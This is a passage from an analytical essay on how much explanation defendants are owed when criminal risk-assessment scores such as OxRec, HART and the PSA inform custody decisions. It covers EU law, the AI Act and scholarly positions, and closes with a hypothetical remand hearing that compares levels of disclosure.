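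Both laws also limit their protections for automated decisions to those based solely on automated processing, and a judge who reads a score makes the decision personally. The Court of Justice narrowed this exception in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It treated a score as a decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a score would be an automated decision under a rule like Louisiana's, where a moderate score determines the outcome, but probably not where a judge weighs it with ten other facts.

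A defendant may have a stronger claim under the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds criminal courts when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice relied on that right in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about software that screens air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. It held that a person the system flags must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judge, and normally the person too, must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them.

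That ruling concerned a different EU law and airline screening rather than sentencing. But it involved police work, and the loss of liberty is more serious than extra questions at an airport or the refusal of a phone contract. It would be strange if CK could demand an explanation of her credit score but a suspect could not demand one for a score used to detain him. A defence lawyer can reasonably use *Dun & Bradstreet* to show what a good explanation contains, but should base the right to receive one on the Charter and national criminal procedure.

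### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers police and courts. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of a person offending or reoffending, where the assessment is not based solely on profiling. The Act's definition of these authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so it should normally cover prisons and probation services. A separate entry in the list covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. The Act bans tools that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, except for systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

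Article 86 lets a person ask an agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a listed high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the agency bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if the decision is not based solely on automated processing, so it suits custody cases in which an official makes the final choice.

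The right does not entitle a person to see the weights. If Daniel lived in the EU, an agency might tell him that his score of 4 put him on monitoring level 3, and that the judge also considered the seriousness of the charge. That would explain the role of the score, but not why a pending charge is worth three points. Other EU or national laws may also restrict the right.

The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed most of the duties that would support such an explanation, including those on data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight.

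| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
| 2 August 2026 | The original date for the rules on Annex III systems, now postponed |
| 2 December 2027 | The new date for those rules |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 86 is outside the chapter that the amendments postponed, so a defendant could argue that the right has existed since August 2026. The argument looks weak, because the rules that classify a tool as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. Older tools come under the high-risk rules before 2030 only if their design changes significantly. A prison service could therefore avoid those rules until then by leaving a tool's design alone, which gives agencies a reason to put off improvements.

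### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

These duties apply only to AI systems, so the Dutch probation service's position on OxRec matters. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people.

The probation service can reasonably argue that OxRec is not an AI system under the EU AI Act, because its program only applies fixed weights and a fixed formula and learns nothing from the case. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, also exclude some uses of established methods such as linear and logistic regression from the Act's definition.

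The opposing argument starts with how OxRec was developed. A statistical procedure estimated its weights from Swedish prison records rather than an expert choosing them, and the preamble counts learning from data as a form of inference. OxRec's output is also a prediction that influences decisions about liberty, which is the kind of output the Act is concerned with. The passage in the guidelines appears in a discussion of mathematical optimisation, so it may not have been meant for tools that predict reoffending.

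The boundary could become awkward for RisCanvi, which uses expert-chosen points for some outcomes and logistic regression for others. On one reading of the Act, a Catalan prisoner could demand an explanation of their rating for general reoffending but not for violent reoffending, though the same software produces both ratings from the same interview.

The Act is probably best read as covering any tool whose weights were learned from data, however short the formula. Excluding simple formulas would spare agencies some paperwork for tools that are easy to inspect, but OxRec was easy to inspect and was still wrong for about seven years. The Act's requirements for testing and record-keeping are aimed at faults of that kind. Until a court decides, an agency that wants to be safe should meet the high-risk duties, which should take little work for a formula with 13 inputs.

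### What each regime provides

The rows below give the minimum that each ruling or law secures. A court can always order more in a particular case.

| Regime | Defendant or prisoner | Defence expert | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin sentencing | The scores, the listed answers and a notice of the tool's limits | The same papers, without the weights | The cautions, but no formula |
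| *Flores*, New York federal court | Nothing directly | Two regression models and the norm group data, on paper and under strict conditions | Nothing |
| *Ewert*, Canadian federal prisons | A prison service that must take reasonable steps to check its tools | A legal basis for asking about validation, but no access to formulas | No specific right |
| Idaho, pretrial tools | All calculations and data behind their own score | The same, plus the records used to build and validate the tool | The records used to build and validate the tool |
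| California, pretrial tools | The published items and weights | The same, plus validation studies | Items, weights and validation studies |
| Virginia, since July 2025 | A human decision-maker and existing rights to object | No specific right | No specific right |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | An intelligible explanation of an automated decision | Whatever the authority or court releases after weighing trade secrets | No specific right |
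| Directive 2016/680, police and criminal justice in the EU | Access to their own data, with exceptions, and human intervention in solely automated decisions | Whatever national criminal procedure allows | No specific right |
| AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | An explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | No direct right to the technical documentation, which goes to regulators | Very little, since law enforcement tools go in a non-public part of the EU register |

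## Judging how much explanation a custody decision needs

Courts and legislatures disagree about how much of a risk score a defendant may see, so the law alone cannot settle how much explanation is enough for a custody decision. Researchers disagree too. Some would accept only a readable model, while others would accept a clear account of how the tool works and what its results mean. Still others think tested accuracy matters more than the inner workings. Some of the people behind HART hold this last view, but they also want certain decisions made without risk tools.

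### The argument for a right to a readable model

Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, want courts and legislatures to presume against black boxes in criminal cases. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When the state uses a score against someone, the defence and the judge must be able to understand and challenge it.
2. Only a readable model allows this, because an explanation added to a black box is a guess about what the model did.
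3. A readable model costs little or no accuracy.
4. The state should therefore use a readable model unless it can justify doing otherwise.

The third step is an empirical claim, and the studies from Florida, Kentucky and Catalonia broadly support it for reoffending scores. Garrett and Rudin accept that a future system might have a large advantage, but they would let the state use it only after the state had shown why a readable model would be inadequate. They would require something like a "compelling state interest", one of the hardest tests to meet in American constitutional law. National security might justify secrecy, for example, if independent researchers had vetted the model.

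The presumption determines who has to prove what. New York's highest court let prosecutors rely on secret DNA software and expected the defence to show a "particularized" need for access, which is hard to do without seeing the software. Suppose a prison service prefers a black box with an AUC of 0.72 to a points scale with an AUC of 0.71. Under the presumption, the service would have to explain why ranking one more pair in 100 correctly justifies using a score that nobody can follow.

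The second step is weaker because the cases cited for it mostly support disclosure. Garrett and Rudin describe several errors that were found only when outsiders examined the systems. A federal judge ordered New York City to disclose the code of its program for analysing DNA mixtures, experts found serious flaws, and the city stopped using it. New Jersey's supreme court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to hand over its code, and reviewers found significant errors there too. The New York program had been secret because the city refused to release it, and its designers had not set out to make it unreadable.

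Their stronger argument is that added explanations tend to fail for people close to a cut-off, who need them most. But "only" is too strong, because the defence can get a true answer by rerunning a black box with one entry corrected. To do that, the lawyer has to know which entry to change, whereas a one-page formula shows every entry that could matter.

A right to a readable model would also leave much of the decision unexplained. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a response to Rudin and her co-authors, notes that risk is only one part of what a court considers, and that "there is no decision-making equation". Two judges can read the same published score, weigh it differently against the charge and the defendant's home life, and never say how. Garrett and Rudin themselves note that a simple pretrial formula may surprise judges, who might expect the current charge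 to count heavily even though the new-arrest score ignores it. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already reflects the charge, or may count the charge separately without saying so.

This objection does not refute their argument, since a defendant who cannot understand the score is worse off than one who can. But the defendant also needs the judge to state how the score affected the outcome, which no formula can show.

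### A clear account without the source code

Moore and colleagues, in *Communications of the ACM*, also reject black boxes in criminal justice, but they think that publishing source code is generally "neither sufficient nor necessary". Most defendants can't read code, and a tester can learn a lot by running the program. An explanation should let decision-makers and the people affected follow the tool's logic, and let independent testers check the developers' claims. The state owes people a clear description of the method, the inputs and weights, the reasons for choosing them, and how officials use the result.

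The duty to give reasons for the weights requires more than publishing the formula. The PSA, for example, assigns three points for a pending charge. The agency would have to explain how it chose that input and which records the number came from, which would give the defence something to test.

Moore and colleagues also want a tool to report when it is less certain, for example because few people in the training data had a similar record. In Bernalillo County, 361 of the 1,862 cases with Daniel's pair of scores involved a new arrest. Allowing only for chance, the underlying rate is between about 18 and 21 per cent. With only 20 such cases and four arrests, it could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. Reporting "about 20 per cent" in both situations would be accurate but would hide a difference that a judge ought to know about.

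One proposal, that courts disregard a prediction that is highly unusual or hard to justify, could backfire. It protects a defendant from a bizarre high score, but it also gives a sceptical judge a reason to discard a surprising low one. The judges in the Utah trial already rejected nearly three-quarters of the tool's recommendations for release.

OxRec is a counterexample to the claim that a clear account is enough, because the program did not follow its published method. Moore and colleagues require independent testing, which should have caught the swapped formulas, but test cases could easily have missed the six-month rule. An independent reviewer therefore needs the source code, though the defendant may not.

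### Accuracy as the main test

Oswald and colleagues, who included members of HART's own team, warn against holding algorithms to an "idealistic standard of accuracy" that does not exist in reality. Kent and colleagues developed this view in 2026. Police and courts have to judge risk whether or not they have a tool. Unaided people judge it inconsistently, and their biases are hard to inspect, whereas anyone with the outcomes can count a tool's errors. If a tool is even slightly fairer and more accurate, there is a strong case that it is the lesser evil. In support, they cite a review of 31 studies that compared tools directly with unstructured human judgement, and say the evidence generally favours the tools. (One of the co-authors, Seena Fazel, helped to develop OxRec, though the group avoided case studies in which its members had a stake.)

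Kent and colleagues want a tool's source code to be available at least to the people who choose and oversee it. They also say it should be possible to work out afterwards which inputs produced a result and how the tool combined them. Yet they accept that publishing the code of a random forest would not make the weight of each input clear, so it is difficult to see how HART could have met their own test.

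Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, suggest explaining a tool by its goals and how well it achieves them. For HART, that would have meant publishing which errors the force chose to avoid and how often each type occurred. Suspects would have learned why the tool tended to overstate risk, but could not have used this to find a mistake in their own record.

The main weakness in relying on accuracy is that a tool that is right about 70 people in 100 may be wrong about the person in court because of one false entry, and an average accuracy figure can't reveal that error. Comparing a black box only with unaided human judgement also leaves out a third option, a readable tool. If the readable tool is about as accurate, human failings don't justify using the black box. Its advantage over human judgement can also be small, as with HART, which was only 1.6 percentage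 points more accurate than Durham's officers.

*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* objects to opaque tools even when they are fair and more accurate than people. Citizens have no practical choice but to depend on the police and courts, which hold a monopoly on lawful force. Such an institution deserves full trust only if it is competent, it has arrangements that make it do what people rely on it to do, and people have good reason to believe both. The paper's example of failure is the Rampart scandal in Los Angeles, which implicated as many as 70 police officers. An internal inquiry found inadequate supervision, which the paper argues would have been a failing even if no officer had taken advantage of it.

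A secret tool that happens to work well is in a similar position. Independent test results are good evidence that it works. But a prisoner like Glenn Rodriguez also needs evidence that the system would detect a mistake about him, which a published AUC doesn't provide.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Judges cannot fully explain themselves either. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes the argument that people build on this fact, but sets it out clearly:

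1. Opaque AI is no less transparent than a human decision-maker.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to complain that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. The complaint is therefore a mistake.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, drawing on research showing that people are often unaware of their own biases and invent reasons afterwards. For instance, judges seem about as susceptible as jurors to prejudicial publicity. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to support it.

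Zerilli and colleagues then ask what kind of explanation people normally accept. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain behaviour: by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. Saying that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her choice without any account of her neurons. Courts accept this kind of explanation from judges and have never required an account of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should meet the same standard, so a comparable statement about a score, such as "mainly because of the pending charge", should usually be enough. They support a legal right to an explanation, but not a demand for the "innards" of the tool.

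The legal scholar Vincent Chiao makes a related argument about sentencing. As *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* summarises it, computers should be compared with present practice, not with an ideal that nobody has achieved. The chapter replies that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing what the ideal is. In Catalonia, for example, the new scoring model would find more reoffenders than RisCanvi but wrongly flag more people, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the prison service should aim for.

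Defenders of a higher standard for machines often argue that judges give reasons and that higher courts can review them. Zerilli and colleagues answer that stated reasons may hide the real ones and that rights of appeal are limited. Both points are true, but a judge's reasons have a legal function even when they are incomplete. If a judge refuses bail because the defendant missed two court dates, and the record shows only one, a higher court can overturn the decision whatever the judge privately thought. But if a list of contributions to a black-box score wrongly names the pending charge as the main factor, disproving the list does not change the score.

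A wrong weight in a risk score can also affect more cases than one judge's prejudice. In a court with 20 judges who share the work equally, one judge's prejudice affects about one case in 20, and a defendant may get a different judge next time. A wrong weight affects every case in which that input counts, and an appeal court may see the same score.

An error repeated this way is easier to find and correct. Zerilli and colleagues make a similar point about bias, which they consider harder to remove from a person than from training data. But somebody has to find the error first, which is a reason to open the tool to inspection. An audit that took 100 hours would come to only about eight seconds for each of the 43,500 OxRec assessments made in a year.

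Some faults also require an explanation at the level of design. "Mainly because of drug misuse" could have been a sensible summary even of an OxRec score that came from the wrong formula. In later work, Zerilli still held that an explanation in terms of reasons will often be enough, but considered when a deeper one is necessary. A deeper explanation is surely necessary when someone suspects a malfunction.

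The comparison between judge and machine also fits custody decisions badly because the score doesn't replace the judge. If a judge who can't fully explain a decision consults a score that nobody can explain, the defendant has to contend with two obscure influences instead of one. The second step of the argument as Hill states it is also doubtful, because if judges are opaque, that might be a reason to ask more of them.

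The double-standard argument is right that a defendant doesn't need a technical description of every calculation, any more than they need a scan of the judge's brain. But the argument was motivated by a worry that strict rules would keep powerful new methods out of the fields with most to gain, and risk scoring has so far gained very little from those methods.

### Decisions that no explanation can open to a score

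Oswald and colleagues would exclude algorithms from decisions about the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial because such decisions affect society and people's welfare too much for an emerging technology to influence them. Explaining the score better would not reduce those effects.

Kent and colleagues reply that somebody still has to assess the risk, and without a tool that person will rely on unaided judgement. This is somewhat persuasive for bail hearings, where the court has to consider what the defendant might do if released. But it doesn't apply to questions that aren't about risk. A forecast of future arrests doesn't show whether the defendant committed a burglary, or how long a sentence the burglary deserves.

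The rule proposed by Oswald and colleagues is hard to apply to remand, which means detention before trial. A remand decision depends partly on risk, but Kent and colleagues note that remand can stop a person from preparing their defence effectively, and preparing a defence is part of a fair trial. Taken strictly, the rule might therefore exclude risk tools from remand decisions.

A rule that no score should decide custody on its own would be narrower and easier to apply. It would rule out Louisiana's automatic bar on parole, however well the state explained its scores.

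### One remand hearing, four levels of disclosure

According to *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, people often complain about opacity but rarely say exactly what is wrong with it. The problem is easier to see in a single case.

In a hypothetical case, Owen, 23, has spent the night in a cell after his arrest for burglary. The prosecutor wants him remanded and relies on a score from an invented points scale that predicts a new arrest before trial. A score of 9 or more counts as high risk.

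| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 23 | 2 |
| Charge pending | 3 |
| Two earlier convictions | 2 |
| Two missed court dates | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** |

One of the missed dates is a mistake, because Owen was in police custody that day.

If a defendant sees only the inputs to his risk score, he can spot a mistake in them and ask for a correction. He can also object that a pending charge is only an accusation. But his lawyer cannot tell the judge whether either point affects his risk band.

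With the contributions as well, the lawyer knows that the missed dates added 3 points, but still can't tell whether Owen's corrected score would be high risk. If a single missed date is worth 2 points, his corrected score is 9 and he remains high risk. If it is worth 1, his score is 8 and he is no longer high risk.

The full formula gives 1 point for one missed date and 3 for two or more, so the lawyer can work out that the corrected score is 8. It also shows that a pending charge adds as many points as two missed dates, but the lawyer has no evidence that this weighting is wrong.

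The data and a software audit would supply that evidence, if it exists. Suppose that among local defendants who were released, 25 per cent of those with a pending charge had a new arrest, compared with 23 per cent of those without one. Three points for a pending charge would then look excessive, although the lawyer would still need to compare people with similar records. The data would also show error rates by race and sex. The audit would show whether the live program gives 1 point for a single missed date. If it gave 2 by mistake, a rerun would leave Owen in the high band and make his lawyer's correct arithmetic look wrong.

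| Purpose | Inputs only | Inputs with contributions | Full formula | Formula, data and software audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong fact | Yes, but without knowing if it matters | Yes, with a rough idea of its effect | Yes, with the corrected score | Yes, with a check on the program |
| Dispute a weight | No | Barely | Partly, because the evidence is missing | Yes |
| Object to an input | Yes | Yes, with its effect on Owen | Yes | Yes |
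| Detect discrimination | Only the open use of a trait such as sex | Only the open use of such a trait | Partly | Yes, if there are enough cases |
| Review on appeal | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes, if the judge recorded how the score counted |

The third column is based on a formula that people can read. If Owen's score came from a random forest, publishing the model would not help him much at the hearing, and his lawyer would need a working copy of it to test the correction.

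For remand, all five purposes matter, so the state should reach the fourth level before it uses the tool. Owen can't commission an audit overnight and shouldn't have to. The agency can arrange one in advance, publish the results and let defence experts examine the data. At the hearing, Owen needs his inputs, his points, the formula and enough time to read them. The judge needs to say what part the score played in the decision.

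### The same score for a support programme

Now suppose that a high score only entitles Owen to a place on a voluntary programme that helps with housing and addiction, and that he can refuse it without consequences. He might be offered help he doesn't need because of the mistaken court date, but he can't be jailed because of it. Kent and colleagues suggest that an excess of false positives may be acceptable when a tool is used to offer extra protection and unacceptable when it is used to decide remand. Garrett and Rudin likewise allow that the burden of justifying a black box may vary with its use, and contrast police use of facial recognition with its use to speed up airport security.

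| Purpose | Minimum for remand | Minimum for the support programme |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong fact | Inputs and formula | Inputs, and a rerun on request |
| Dispute a weight | Formula and local data | Regular tests by the agency |
| Object to an input | Inputs and their contributions | Inputs |
| Detect discrimination | Results by group, open to the defence | Results by group, open to an independent overseer |
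| Review on appeal | The full record and the judge's reasons | A short record of the score and the decision |

The requirement on discrimination hardly changes, because a programme with too few places can still harm the people it leaves out. If 60 people qualify for 40 places and 20 of them qualify by mistake, some of those who need help will not get a place.

The lower standard applies only if the programme offers just extra help. A place on Durham's Checkpoint could also spare someone a conviction. A person whose forecast rules them out of a scheme like that could lose much more than a housing appointment, and needs an explanation closer to the one for remand.

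Agencies also reuse scores for new purposes. Louisiana first used TIGER to allocate services and later to bar people from parole. An agency that adopts a tool under the lower standard should therefore keep its scores out of custody decisions until reviewers have checked the tool against the higher one.
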